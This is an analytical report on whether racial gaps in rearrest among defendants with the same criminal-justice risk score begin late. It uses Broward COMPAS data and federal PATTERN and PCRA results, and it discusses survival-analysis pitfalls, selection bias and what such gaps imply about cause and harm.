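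The formula can also be solved for the average ratio over the first nine months that would produce a z of 2.83. This requires the number of arrests by day 270, which Han and colleagues do not report. If 300 of the 901 arrests had occurred by then, the average ratio was about 1.39. It was about 1.31 if 450 had occurred, and about 1.25 if 640 had. For the ratio to be below 1.25, more than 70% of the arrests would have to fall in the first nine months, although the median potential follow-up was 27 months.

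These early ratios are probably somewhat too high, because the onset is defined as the first day when z is large enough, and that tends to be a day when chance has pushed z up. Even so, the figures suggest that the gap in the first nine months was about as large as the gap over the whole period.

A disparity that began in month four or five is harder to rule out. Suppose 400 arrests had occurred by day 270, and the two groups had equal rates during the first 200 arrests. The ratio would then have to be about 1.8 during the next 200 for z to reach 2.83 by day 270, and fall to between 1.2 and 1.3 afterwards to produce the observed whole-period ratio. This is possible, but a constant ratio explains the same figures more simply.

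ProPublica's Cox model cannot show whether the disparity arises late or is only detected late. Its hazard ratio of 1.32 for low-risk defendants has a confidence interval from about 1.17 to 1.49, so there is fairly strong evidence of a gap in these records. But the model fits one constant ratio to the whole follow-up period, so it would give a similar figure for a steady gap and for one that started at zero and grew.

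### Percentage-point gaps under constant rates

Disparities can also seem to emerge over time because people often describe them in percentage points. Suppose white defendants have a constant hazard of 0.10 arrests per person per year and Black defendants have one of 0.125. The share of a group with a new arrest by year t is 1 − e^(−hazard × t). The table applies these rates to a group the size of the low-risk category, assuming everyone stays under observation until a new arrest.

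| Time since release | White defendants with a new arrest | Black defendants with a new arrest | Gap in percentage points | Expected arrests | Expected z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5% | 3.1% | 0.6 | 125 | 1.2 |
| 9 months | 7.2% | 8.9% | 1.7 | 366 | 2.1 |
| 1 year | 9.5% | 11.8% | 2.2 | 481 | 2.4 |
| 3 years | 25.9% | 31.3% | 5.4 | 1,294 | 4.0 |

The gap at three years is nine times the gap at three months, even though the hazard ratio is 1.25 throughout. The two survival curves would nearly touch at first and then spread apart, which a reader could easily mistake for a growing influence of housing or employment. The gap would keep widening for almost nine years, peak at about eight percentage points, and then shrink as most people in both groups had a new arrest.

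The expected z in this example reaches 2.83 after about 16 months, but the real statistic crossed that value in month nine. Rearrests may have been more concentrated in the first months than a constant hazard allows, the true ratio may be above 1.25, or chance may have contributed, and none of these explanations involves a delayed start.

The widening gap still matters to the people affected. An auditor who reports only the three-month disparity of one person in every two hundred will understate a gap that later reaches five in every hundred. But longer follow-up would then show a steady disparity adding up over time, and an auditor with a large enough sample could have found it in the early data.

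### Delayed effects in cancer trials

Medical researchers have studied real delays most closely in trials of immunotherapy, a cancer treatment that takes time to work because it must first activate the patient's immune system. According to *The Inverse Log-Rank Test*, the survival curves in such trials typically show a small, insignificant difference at first, and may cross, before they separate. *Treating non-responders* gives the example of a trial of the drug nivolumab, in which the curves overlap in the early months and separate later.

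In these trials the hazard ratio itself changes. It starts close to one and moves away when the treatment begins to work, so the hazards are not proportional. Non-proportional hazards are common enough to affect how researchers choose their methods. *On window mean survival time with interval-censored data* (2025) cites a finding that 24% of oncology studies had them as of 2016.

A late effect weakens the ordinary log-rank test because early events add variance but no difference between the groups. *A Bayesian Optimal Phase II Design for Randomized Immunotherapy Trials* (2025) measured this loss of power in simulated trials where a treatment had no effect until a set date and then cut the event rate by more than half. The ordinary test detected the benefit in 40% to 51% of trials. It needed 166 to 212 patients to reach 85% power, depending on the length of the delay. A Bayesian design that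 allowed for the delay had 92% to 94% power in the same comparison.

Early analyses can also lead to wrong decisions. *A change point-based analysis procedure for improving the success rate of decision-making* warns that a planned interim analysis may end the trial of a useful drug, since many of the events by that date occur before the drug takes effect. An audit that clears a risk score after six months could be wrong for the same reason if the harm actually starts later.

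The comparison with recidivism has limits. Before a trial begins, immunologists have a biological reason to expect a delay and some idea of its length. They also assign patients at random, so the two groups start out alike. The idea that disadvantages in housing and work accumulate after release doesn't predict when rearrest rates should diverge. Some disadvantages, such as having nowhere to live, could have their largest effect in the first weeks.

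### Evidence that would show a late start

The most direct test is to estimate a hazard ratio and confidence interval for each period of follow-up. If the disparity arose late, the ratio would be near one in the early months and clearly above one later. Han and colleagues do not report ratios by period, although the data would allow it.

The Broward sample may be too small to give a clear answer, because finding out when a gap starts takes considerably more data than finding out whether it exists. The margin of error depends on the number of arrests in each period. Suppose 300 of the 900 arrests came early, when the true ratio was 1.0, and 600 came later, when it was 1.3. The difference between the two log ratios would be 0.26, with a standard error of about 0.14. A comparison at the 5% level would detect such a change less than half the time.

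Analysts can also test for proportional hazards without dividing follow-up into periods. *Testing the proportional hazards assumption in case-cohort analysis* (Xue, Xie and colleagues, 2013) describes the standard check, which uses Schoenfeld residuals. In the recidivism example, each arrest is coded 1 if the person is Black and 0 if white, and the residual is this value minus the fitted model's probability that a person arrested at that time is Black. The residuals show no trend over time if the hazard ratio is constant, but tend to be negative early and positive late if it rises, so the analyst looks for a correlation between the residuals and follow-up time.

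Statisticians disagree about the value of testing for proportional hazards. In a tutorial, Stensrud and Hernán called such tests "unnecessary" because hazards are rarely proportional in medical studies, and recommended reading a single hazard ratio as a weighted average over time. Sjölander and Dickman (2024), in *Why test for proportional hazards*, replied that no model assumption holds exactly, and worried that readers would stop checking this one. Stensrud and Hernán's objection has less force here, because an auditor who wants to know whether a disparity begins late is interested in the change itself, not just in whether a model is adequate. But like a log-rank test, a test of proportionality can miss a real change if the sample is small, so a non-significant result doesn't rule one out.

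A weighted log-rank test counts some events more heavily than others. If the analyst expects a delayed disparity, giving later events more weight will detect it more often than the ordinary test. The weights need a justification from outside the data. An analyst who sees the curves separate in month nine, and then gives full weight to arrests after month nine, has tailored the test to the result. *A modified weighted log-rank test for confirmatory trials* reports a further problem, found by Magirr and Burman. When a new treatment is worse than the control, a test that gives early events less weight can too often show the treatment to be better. In a recidivism study, a late-weighted test could likewise show a disparity against one group while missing an earlier disparity against the other.

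Researchers can hedge by combining tests that are sensitive to different patterns, but this requires a larger sample. The joint test in *An approach to trial design and analysis* needs about 20% more events than the log-rank test when the hazards are proportional. For a hazard ratio of 0.75 and 90% power, that means 613 events instead of 509.

Analysts can also compare the groups' average time without an event up to a chosen date. This is the restricted mean survival time, which equals the area under the survival curve up to that date. It is easy to explain because the difference between two groups is measured in days. *On window mean survival time with interval-censored data* discusses a variant that uses the area between two dates, which lets an analyst examine one part of follow-up on its own.

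Neither version can distinguish a disparity that starts late from a constant one unless the analyst compares the result with what a constant hazard ratio would predict. With the constant hazards of 0.10 and 0.125, Black defendants average 2.4 fewer arrest-free days than white defendants in the first nine months, and about 30 fewer between month nine and the end of year three. The second window is three times as long, but the difference is more than twelve times as large. Most of the increase comes from arrests in the first window, because a person arrested in month six has no arrest-free days in the second.

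An auditor needs an equivalence test to claim that there was no meaningful early gap. The auditor chooses the largest ratio between the groups' rates that wouldn't matter, then checks whether the confidence interval for the early period lies entirely within that margin. With a margin of 1.25 in either direction and an observed ratio of exactly one, this takes about 220 arrests. With a margin of 1.10, it takes about 1,200, more than there were in the whole low-risk category in up to 39 months. The Broward records might therefore be enough to rule out a large early gap, but not to show that the groups had nearly equal rates.

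### When the people at highest risk leave first

Even precise hazard ratios for each period can be misleading. The ratio for year two compares only people who had no event in year one, and those people may differ from the original groups. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made this argument in a 2010 commentary, using a large randomised trial of hormone therapy. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* (Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial's hazard ratio was 1.81 in the first year and fell to about 0.70 after six years. Taken literally, these ratios would mean that the treatment harmed women at first and protected them later.

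Hernán's alternative explanation was that some women were more susceptible than others. If the treatment was harmful throughout, it would cause early events among the susceptible women who took it, leaving fewer susceptible women in the treated group over time. The remaining treated women would then look healthier than the remaining untreated women. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* describes this as a loss of randomisation, because the groups are comparable on day one, but their members who are still event-free later are not.

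In the simplest case, selection pulls a hazard ratio that indicates harm towards one. It would make a constant racial disparity in rearrest seem to fade, and might hide one that was growing. But selection can also produce the opposite pattern. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) describes a hypothetical breast cancer trial in which half the patients have a more aggressive cancer that the treatment does not affect. In the other half, the treatment halves the event rate throughout. The overall hazard ratio starts at 0.83, and the paper's figures imply that it falls to about 0.78 by year five. The benefit seems to grow, although it is constant within each half, because patients with the aggressive cancer die or relapse sooner and make up less of the remaining group over time.

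A similar mixture could create a false late onset in recidivism data. In an invented example, half of each racial group has an arrest rate of 0.40 per year. In the other half, the rate is 0.05 for white defendants and 0.10 for Black defendants. The overall Black-to-white ratio of arrest rates is 1.11 at release. Three years later, most of the people with the high rate have had a new arrest and left the comparison, and the ratio among the rest is 1.33. An auditor would see a disparity that grows with time since release, although no individual's risk has changed.

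The size of this selection effect depends on the hidden differences in risk and on how many people have the event. Abrahamowicz and colleagues simulated trials with an unmeasured risk factor and a constant treatment effect. When the factor raised the event rate no more than fivefold, it reduced the overall log hazard ratio by less than 20%. To make a harmful treatment seem protective in some years, the factor had to raise the rate about twentyfold in half the participants. In simulations where fewer than 15% of people had an event, even a tenfold risk factor never biased the hazard ratios for individual years towards one by more than 18% on the log scale. The hormone trial had 335 events among about 16,000 women, so selection alone is unlikely to explain its reversal. The later hazard ratio of 0.70 was also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 1.14.

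Similarly, *Uncovering hidden influences* (Strobel, 2025) examined data from actual randomised trials and concluded that this selection had no material effect on the trials' hazard ratios.

About 20% of the low-risk defendants were arrested again, which is slightly above the range in which the simulations found only small biases. In one simulated trial with almost the same share of events, a hidden factor raised the event rate tenfold in a quarter of participants, and the overall log hazard ratio was 18% too low. A bias of that size would turn a true hazard ratio of 1.31 into an observed 1.25. However, these simulations used the same relative effect for everyone, so they don't cover the mixture that makes a gap appear to grow. They also used random assignment, whereas Black and white defendants with the same score may differ in many ways on the day of release.

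Some hazard ratios rise for reasons other than selection. *Point*, a commentary on study design in epidemiology, notes that randomised trials and observational studies of hormone therapy and breast cancer both found a slow increase in cumulative risk and signs of a rising hazard ratio. Agreement between different kinds of study is stronger evidence of a real delay than a pattern in one set of records.

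Dumas and Stensrud recommend comparing survival curves instead, because the difference between two curves at a given date counts everyone who started, which avoids the selection problem. To judge timing, an auditor could plot that difference against follow-up time, alongside the difference a constant hazard ratio would produce. With constant hazards of 0.10 and 0.125, the gap grows by about half a percentage point every three months from the day of release. If the disparity started late, the gap would stay near zero for several months before growing.

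## Do other recidivism studies show the same pattern?

Two US federal risk tools offer the best check on the Broward result, because researchers have compared Black and white people with the same score on each. Neither tool shows a disparity that clearly begins late. For PATTERN, a prison tool, some gaps widen in percentage points as follow-up gets longer, but a constant ratio between the groups' rates would produce much of that widening. On PATTERN's main outcome, the gap among men is in the opposite direction from Broward's and shrinks over time.

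### Racial gaps without risk scores

Some studies compare how soon Black and white people return to jail without holding a risk score constant. Jung, Spjeldnes and Yamatani (2010), in *Recidivism and Survival Time*, compared whether and how soon Black and white men returned to jail after release. They expected Black men to return more often and sooner. The publisher's summary, Social Work Blog's *New from Social Work Research Journal* (2010), notes that older Black men returned less than younger ones. The effect of race depended on the men's other characteristics, so a single racial gap for the whole sample leaves out much of the variation.

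A raw gap like this can grow with longer follow-up just because the groups differ in age or criminal record, and a risk score might fully account for those differences. Federal data show how misleading raw gaps can be. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019. The table gives the share of men who were rearrested or returned to federal custody.

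| Time since release | White men | Black men | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 27.2% | 29.2% | 2.0 |
| 2 years | 37.2% | 42.1% | 4.9 |
| 3 years | 43.2% | 50.0% | 6.8 |

The raw gap between Black and white men more than tripled from the first year to the third. But among men with the same PATTERN score, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely than white men to have a new arrest or return to custody within three years. Black men's scores averaged about 43 and white men's about 30, which implied a larger gap in outcomes than the one that occurred.

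### PATTERN at one, two and three years

PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) scores federal prisoners on items such as age, criminal history and conduct in prison. Those with a low enough rating can earn extra time credits towards early release. The tool has separate versions for men and women, and for general and violent recidivism. General recidivism means a return to federal custody or a new arrest for anything except most traffic offences. Violent recidivism means a new arrest for a violent offence.

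The government's consultants calculated the PATTERN scores retrospectively, because everyone in the data had left prison before the tool came into use in January 2020. Decisions based on PATTERN can't have caused the differences between groups, so the federal results are evidence about how well a score predicts, not about the effects of a deployed system. In Broward County, by contrast, officials saw the COMPAS scores and could act on them.

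The consultants fitted a regression that predicts recidivism from score and race, which gives the average difference in probability between Black and white people with the same score. A March 2023 report from the Office of Justice Programs includes this difference for general recidivism at three follow-up lengths, for people released in fiscal year 2018.

| Time since release | Black men compared with white men | Black women compared with white women |
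|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −6.9 points | −2.5 points |
| 2 years | −6.1 points | −5.8 points |
| 3 years | −5.0 points | −6.9 points |

A negative number means Black people had the lower rate, so the tool overpredicted their risk relative to white people's. With longer follow-up, the gap shrinks for men but grows for women. In a one-year audit, the women's gap would have been less than half its three-year size.

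The women's figures do show a within-score disparity that widens over time, although white women have the higher recidivism. Part of the widening occurs because rates rose in both groups. In the low-risk category, which contains about half the women, 13% of Black women and 20% of white women had an event within one year, and 26% and 38% did within three. The gap nearly doubled in percentage points, but the Black rate stayed at about two-thirds of the white rate. The rest of the widening comes from the medium and high categories, where Black women had the higher rate in the first year and the difference later shrank or reversed. Those categories have fewer than 300 women in each racial group, so chance could easily explain the change.

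The National Institute of Justice describes the one- and two-year results for the 2019 releases as "substantively similar" to the three-year ones but doesn't give the figures. It reports that the three-year gap among men grew from 5.0 points for the 2018 releases to 6.6 points for the 2019 releases. So the same-score gap among men can shrink as follow-up lengthens and still grow from one year's releases to the next.

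### When the gap among low-risk men arises

The federal reports also give the number of people with an event by the end of each year. One can use these counts to calculate a separate rate for each period among people who have not yet had an event. Han and colleagues do not report such rates for Broward. The rates below are for men in the low-risk category of the general tool.

| Period | White men, 2019 releases | Black men, 2019 releases | Black-to-white ratio, 2019 releases | Black-to-white ratio, 2018 releases |
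|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 17.2% | 13.8% | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Year 2 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Year 3 | 8.3% | 8.8% | 1.06 | 1.16 |

The whole difference arises in the first year. After that, Black and white men who are still free of an event have events at almost the same rate. The change between the first and second years is unlikely to be chance, because it appears in both sets of releases and both sets are large. The 2019 releases alone include 3,105 low-risk Black and white men with an event, compared with 901 low-risk defendants with a new arrest in Broward.

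This resembles a late disparity in one respect, because the rate for Black men rises relative to the rate for white men over time. If the third-year ratios held for long enough, the cumulative gap would close and could eventually reverse to match the direction of Broward's. But the third-year ratios are compatible with equal rates, even when the two sets of releases are combined, and the data stop at three years.

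The shift may have several causes. The general outcome combines new arrests with returns to custody, and the published counts do not separate them. If officials sent white men back to prison sooner than Black men with similar scores, the white rate would be higher in the first year regardless of the two groups' arrest rates. Han and colleagues treated returns to custody as censoring, so the two analyses follow different events. Selection may also contribute. More white men leave the comparison in year one, and if they are at highest risk, the white men who remain will look safer than the original group.

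The pandemic is a less likely explanation. The National Institute of Justice warns that COVID-19 precautions and the unrest of summer 2020 may have changed arrest patterns. But the ratio moved close to one in the second year after release both for people released in fiscal 2018, who had been out for about 18 to 29 months by March 2020, and for those released in fiscal 2019, who had been out for about 6 to 17 months.

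### Violent arrests

The gap in violent arrests among men is in the same direction as in Broward. At a given score, Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely than white men to have a violent arrest within three years of a 2019 release, and 3.7 points more likely after a 2018 release. The counts for the 2019 releases show how the gap develops within the violent tool's categories. Each cell lists the white rate, then the Black rate.

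| Violent-risk category | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 3 years | Black-to-white ratio at 1, 2 and 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.9%, 4.4% | 6.0%, 8.6% | 8.7%, 12.1% | 1.5, 1.4, 1.4 |
| Medium | 8.0%, 8.9% | 13.7%, 17.2% | 19.1%, 23.6% | 1.1, 1.3, 1.2 |
| High | 14.3%, 19.5% | 24.7%, 32.9% | 32.1%, 43.0% | 1.4, 1.3, 1.3 |

In the high-risk category, the gap grows from 5 to 11 percentage points, while the ratio barely changes. The low-risk category shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, and its gap is already statistically significant after one year. A longer audit would show larger gaps in both categories, but a one-year audit would also have detected them.

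The medium category is the closest parallel to the Broward finding. The gap is 0.9 points after one year, well within the range of chance, but 3.5 points and clearly significant after two. An auditor who stopped at one year would not have detected a disparity in this category.

Even there, the evidence that the disparity starts late is weak. The first-year data are compatible with any ratio from about 0.9 to 1.4, a range that includes the ratios at two and three years. Among the 2018 releases, the ratio in the medium category was about 1.2 at one, two and three years. The data from both release years are consistent with a steady disparity that happened to look small in the first year of follow-up for one of them.

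These comparisons use broad categories, as the main Broward result does. The high category runs from 32 to 71 points, and Black men within it may have higher scores on average, which would add to the gap. The regression at three years avoids this problem and still shows a disparity. Establishing how much the gap grows among men with identical scores would require the same regression at one and two years.

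Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025) present *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* as the first external validation of PATTERN. Labrecque and Hester also carry out the government's annual reviews as consultants, so the article and the reviews are not independent confirmations.

### The PCRA

Federal probation officers use a different tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), for people they supervise in the community. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, studied the scores and later arrests of 34,794 people. They found that a given score meant essentially the same probability of a new arrest for Black and white people. Lowenkamp worked for the Administrative Office of the US Courts, so he was more closely connected to the tool than an outside auditor would be.

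Black people had higher PCRA scores on average, by about a third of a standard deviation. Criminal history accounted for 66% of that difference. A court or agency that used the scores to decide how to treat people could therefore affect the groups differently, even though the scores predicted equally well for both.

Two groups could have the same share of people arrested by the end of a study even if one group's arrests came mostly in the first months and the other's came later. The PCRA result is therefore evidence against a general tendency for risk scores to leave a racial gap in arrests, but it doesn't show whether a gap appeared and then closed before the study ended.

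None of the independent datasets has a within-score disparity that clearly starts late. In one, the PATTERN data, within-score disparities grow in percentage points with follow-up. The 2018 and 2019 releases count as a single dataset because they come from the same prison system and the same tool. The growing gap in violent arrests is unfavourable to Black men, while the growing gap in general recidivism reflects higher rates among white women.

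### A window error in the COMPAS files

Reanalysing the Broward records cannot produce further independent evidence. ProPublica's Cox model and the test by Han and colleagues use the same arrests, so their agreement shows only that the result holds under both methods. Barenstein observes that a growing number of studies use ProPublica's data to test definitions of fairness, and any that use the processed files without correction inherit their errors.

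The most serious known error is that ProPublica applied the two-year cut-off only to people without a new arrest. Barenstein estimates that, as a result, the main two-year file has over 40% more people with a new arrest than it should.

To see how the error works, suppose that 20% of people are rearrested within one year and 36% within two. Researchers can follow 100 people for two years, but another 100 for only one because they left jail later. By the end of the study, 36 people in the first group and 20 in the second have been rearrested.

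| Treatment of the 100 people with one year of follow-up | Measured one-year rate | Measured two-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out all of them | 20 / 100 = 20% | 36 / 100 = 36% |
| Keep only those with an arrest | 40 / 120 = 33% | 56 / 120 = 47% |
| Keep all, and treat those without an arrest as arrest-free for two years | 40 / 200 = 20% | 56 / 200 = 28% |

ProPublica's files correspond to the middle row. Everyone added to the data has an arrest, so the additions can only raise the recidivism rate. Because the added arrests all happened in the first year, they distort the one-year rate more, making it two-thirds too high, compared with about 30% too high for the two-year rate. An analyst who used such a file to compare early and late disparities would be working with a recidivism curve that has the wrong shape and the wrong level.

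The same mistake can create a gap between groups whose true risks are equal. If everyone in group A left jail early enough for two years of follow-up, but half of group B did not, the measured two-year rates would be 36% for A and 47% for B. Counting the people with short follow-up as arrest-free would give 36% for A and 28% for B, which reverses the false gap.

A survival curve avoids both errors and still uses all 200 people. In the first year 40 of them are arrested, so the curve falls to 80%. Of the 80 people still under observation in the second year, 16 are arrested, so 80% of them finish that year without an arrest. Multiplying the two shares shows that 64% go two years without an arrest, which gives the correct two-year arrest rate of 36%.

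Barenstein found that the error had little effect on ProPublica's false negative rates and overall accuracy. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest who were labeled low risk, so adding more people with new arrests changes it only if they were labeled low risk at a different rate from those already included.

Even with the window corrected, the data would cover only one county's defendants from two years, and the outcome would still record arrests instead of offences. A method that performs well on these data might perform differently in places where the police, the courts or officials' use of the score are different. Processing errors also occur with tools other than COMPAS. The first official review of PATTERN found discrepancies in the scoring and coding of its risk items, and the Justice Department had to rebuild the tool with corrected data before it adopted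 the current version in April 2022.

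## What does a gap between people with the same score tell us about cause and harm?

If a score category fully explains the timing of rearrest, the survival curves for Black and white defendants in that category coincide, so the same share of each group has been rearrested by any given time. When that time is two years, this is calibration by group with a two-year cut-off. The recidivism test in effect tests calibration by group at every cut-off at once, and it does not require a causal diagram.

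A rejection means that something the score category doesn't capture predicts rearrest and differs between the groups. It does not mean that the score caused the difference. For example, the federal PATTERN scores came too late to affect anyone's treatment, yet Black and white people with the same score still had different outcomes.

Han and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the gap among low-risk defendants in Broward County. Under their causal diagram, the gap implies that social context directly affects how soon people are arrested again or returned to custody. There are several objections to this inference, but most of them don't undermine the calibration result.

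### Predictors that the score misses

No risk score uses all the available information perfectly. Suppose that a score gives too little weight to age, so that its low category includes both younger people, 30% of whom have a new arrest, and older people, 15% of whom do. If 60% of the Black defendants in the category are young and 40% of the white defendants are, the arrest rate is 24% for Black defendants and 21% for white defendants. This gap comes entirely from the difference in age, not from housing, jobs or neighbourhoods.

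In the causal diagram, "context" includes the part of age's effect that the score misses. So the formal conclusion that context matters would be correct in this example, but we could not infer anything about social conditions from it.

Han and colleagues answer that their hazard ratio of 1.25 already adjusts for further demographic and charge characteristics. A rough comparison with ProPublica's 1.32 suggests that these characteristics account for about a fifth of the gap on the log scale. Ordinary predictors missing from the records, such as drug use, could still account for some of the rest.

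Random error in a score can also produce a gap. In another invented example, lower-risk defendants have a 15% chance of a new arrest and higher-risk defendants have a 45% chance. Half of the Black defendants and 30% of the white defendants are higher-risk. The score misclassifies 20% of each risk group, regardless of race. Among people labelled low risk, 21% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants have a new arrest. The gap arises because a larger share of the Black defendants labelled low risk are misclassified higher-risk people.

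To check robustness to errors in the scores, Han and colleagues moved a random 10% of Black defendants from the low to the medium category and a random 10% of white defendants from medium to low, and repeated this 100 times. The test rejected the null hypothesis every time, and the largest p-value was 0.013.

This is a mild challenge to the result. Removing Black defendants at random does not change the expected arrest rate of those who remain. Adding about 80 medium-risk white defendants to the 2,362 in the low category raises the white arrest rate only from 17.3% to about 17.8%. In the example above, by contrast, the misplaced people are those most likely to have a new arrest.

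### Comparing people by a score that race affects

Race may influence the score, for instance through past arrests that reflect where police patrol. If it does, comparing people with the same score can make the groups differ in ways they did not before.

Suppose a score adds one point for unstable housing and one for an old arrest on a minor charge, and anyone with fewer than two points is rated low risk. Half of each racial group has unstable housing, which raises the chance of a new arrest from 15% to 35%. Every Black defendant has an old minor arrest and no white defendant does, but these old arrests don't predict new ones. All the white defendants are then rated low risk, and 25% of them are arrested again. Only Black defendants with stable housing are rated low risk, and 15% of them are arrested again. Race and housing are unrelated among all defendants, but selecting people by score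 links the two within the low-risk group.

The distortion in this example raises the white rate, so it would hide a gap like Broward's. It could be one reason white men had higher general recidivism than Black men with the same PATTERN score. Other combinations of causes could have the opposite effect.

This problem does not cause false alarms in the recidivism test. If the null hypothesis is true, context has no direct effect on event times, so a new link between race and housing can't affect them. But once the test has rejected the null hypothesis, this reasoning no longer applies. The hazard ratio of 1.25 describes a difference between two selected groups and is not an estimate of the effect of race or of context.

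### Arrests and offences

A new arrest depends on the police as well as on the defendant. If police make an arrest for 20% of white defendants' offences and 25% of Black defendants' offences, the hazard ratio will be 1.25 even if both groups offend at the same rate. So a fairly small difference in policing could produce the whole gap.

Biased arrest data can also hide a problem. Lum and Shah imagine a city where half of the Black defendants and half of the white defendants reoffend, but the police arrest all of the Black reoffenders and only half of the white ones. A score that predicted arrests perfectly would label Black defendants as future recidivists at twice the rate of white defendants, but the recidivism test would not detect this because the score would be perfectly calibrated.

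Drug and weapons offences are a particular concern because police officers have wide discretion over whom to stop. Lum and Shah examined New York data from the first half of 2009, when drug charges made up about 30% of felony arrests. In Manhattan there were 4.5 felony drug arrests per 1,000 Black residents and 0.3 per 1,000 white residents. Lum and Shah acknowledge that different involvement in drug crime could explain part of this difference. But the arrests date from the peak years of the city's stop-and-frisk policy, and a court later found that officers had applied that policy in a racially discriminatory way.

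Many researchers treat arrests for violent crime as a fairer measure. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues tested this in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), using police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 US states from 2007 to 2016. They kept only incidents with one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or white, and calculated how often an incident led to an arrest.

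Within states, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for robbery and assault. Much of that difference came from lower arrest rates in places where more of the offenders were Black. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put fewer resources into less serious violence against Black victims, or that Black residents with little trust in the police may cooperate less. In their regressions, the direction of the link between race and arrest depended on which crimes they included.

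Policing could thus have inflated or reduced the Broward gap. Florida was not among the 16 states, and the Broward outcome also covers non-violent crimes, for which there is more evidence that police arrest Black people disproportionately. In the Broward records, the share of people who returned to custody without a new offence did not differ detectably by race in any score category. This is some evidence against unequal treatment by probation officers, but it does not cover police arrests.

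### Race as a cause

Interventional parity concerns what would happen if someone changed a defendant's perceived race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that such questions rest on a mistake about what social groups are.

Their main example is a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished when researchers compared applicants to the same department, because women applied more often to competitive departments. A standard causal diagram has arrows from sex to choice of department, from sex to admission, and from department to admission. Analysts then calculate what would happen if they changed one of these links and left the rest alone. Being able to change one link without altering the others is called modularity.

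Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that many supposed effects of sex are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a given society, and they think the same is true of race. If segregated housing and heavy policing are part of what being Black means in an American county, then no intervention can change a person's race while holding those conditions fixed.

Han and colleagues acknowledge the objection. They follow a proposal by the legal scholar James Greiner and the statistician Donald Rubin to study perceptions of race instead of race itself, and they draw conclusions only about groups. Studying perceptions works well for a single decision, such as an employer's response to a name on a job application. It is harder to apply to rearrest, because the intervention would have to change how every police officer, landlord and employer perceived a person's race for months or years.

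A significant disparity does not prove that interventional parity fails. The theorem shows that parity holds if context has no direct effect on event times, but it does not show the converse. Suppose that Black defendants more often live in areas with few jobs, that residents of these areas have more arrests whatever their race, and that race doesn't affect the score. The survival curves will differ and the test will reject. But the diagram treats the link between race and context as an association, so changing perceived race would not change people's addresses or their arrests.

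The calibration reading avoids these difficulties because it requires only records that show each person's group. An auditor can use it without deciding whether race is a cause.

### Competing explanations of the Broward gap

Han and colleagues suggest that unequal access to housing, work and support after release may explain the gap. They cite Jacobs and Skeem (2021), who found that neighbourhood disadvantage and disorder increased recidivism among people at fairly low individual risk but not among those at higher risk. That would fit a disparity that appears only in the low-risk category.

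The Broward gap is less concentrated there than the p-values suggest. The counts in Han and colleagues' paper give these shares, which are not adjusted for length of follow-up.

| Score category | White defendants with a new arrest | Black defendants with a new arrest | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.3% | 22.6% | 5.3 |
| Medium | 31.5% | 35.6% | 4.0 |
| High | 37.1% | 39.8% | 2.6 |

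Chance could easily produce the differences between these three gaps. The low category has by far the most white defendants, which makes a gap there easier to detect. The ratio of the two arrest rates falls more clearly, from 1.30 to 1.07, but in ProPublica's model, differences of this kind between categories were just short of significance. The match with the neighbourhood research is suggestive at best.

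The evidence on re-entry support comes from a field experiment by Castillo, Linardi and Petrie (2024). Han and colleagues report that encouraging people to use support services after release reduced rearrest, and that Black participants benefited most. The experiment is good evidence that such services help, but it doesn't show that a lack of them caused the gap in Broward. To show that, researchers would need to know whether low-risk Black defendants there had less access to support than white defendants.

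Differences in policing are at least as plausible an explanation. If police were more likely to arrest Black defendants for the same conduct, the hazard ratio would be above one from the day of release, which is compatible with the timing of the Broward arrests. In a simple version of this explanation, the ratio would be similar in every score category, so the lower ratios in the medium and high categories count slightly against it.

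We cannot tell from the existing data which of these explanations is right, and several could be true together. Han and colleagues propose linking the arrest records to data on housing, employment and support services. Researchers would also need records of police stops, or of offences that did not lead to an arrest, to distinguish differences in enforcement from differences in behaviour.

### How the use of a score determines who is harmed

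A group can do worse than its score predicts without being the group that the score has harmed. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white defendants have the same score, which predicts a 25% chance of a new arrest, but 30 of the Black defendants and 20 of the white defendants are arrested again.

A court that uses the score to punish might impose one day of supervision for each percentage point of predicted risk. Everyone with a predicted risk of 25% would then get 25 days. If the court used accurate rates for each group instead, Black defendants would get 30 days and white defendants 20. By this measure, using the score is lenient to Black defendants and harsh to white defendants, by five days each.

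An agency that uses the score to allocate help might fund one re-entry programme place for each expected arrest. Each group would get 25 places, which is five fewer than the number of arrests that occur among Black defendants and five more than the number among white defendants. The same miscalibration that reduced Black defendants' punishment would therefore leave them with too little help.

New York's supervised release tool differed in that a high score excluded people from a benefit. Lum and Shah note that one could read the lower arrest rate among the excluded white defendants as bias against them or as a correction for the over-policing of Black and Hispanic people. They add that nobody had checked whether high-risk defendants would benefit from the programme. If these defendants would have benefited most, excluding them was a poor way to prevent arrests.

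These judgements all depend on the outcome measure. If Black and white defendants with the same score offend equally often, and the extra arrests of Black defendants come from policing, a court that treats the two groups alike has not been lenient to either. The judgements also concern group averages, and leniency towards others does not help a person who is wrongly labelled higher-risk. COMPAS can understate the average arrest rate of low-risk Black defendants and still have a higher false positive rate for Black defendants as a whole.

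### Risk without the intervention

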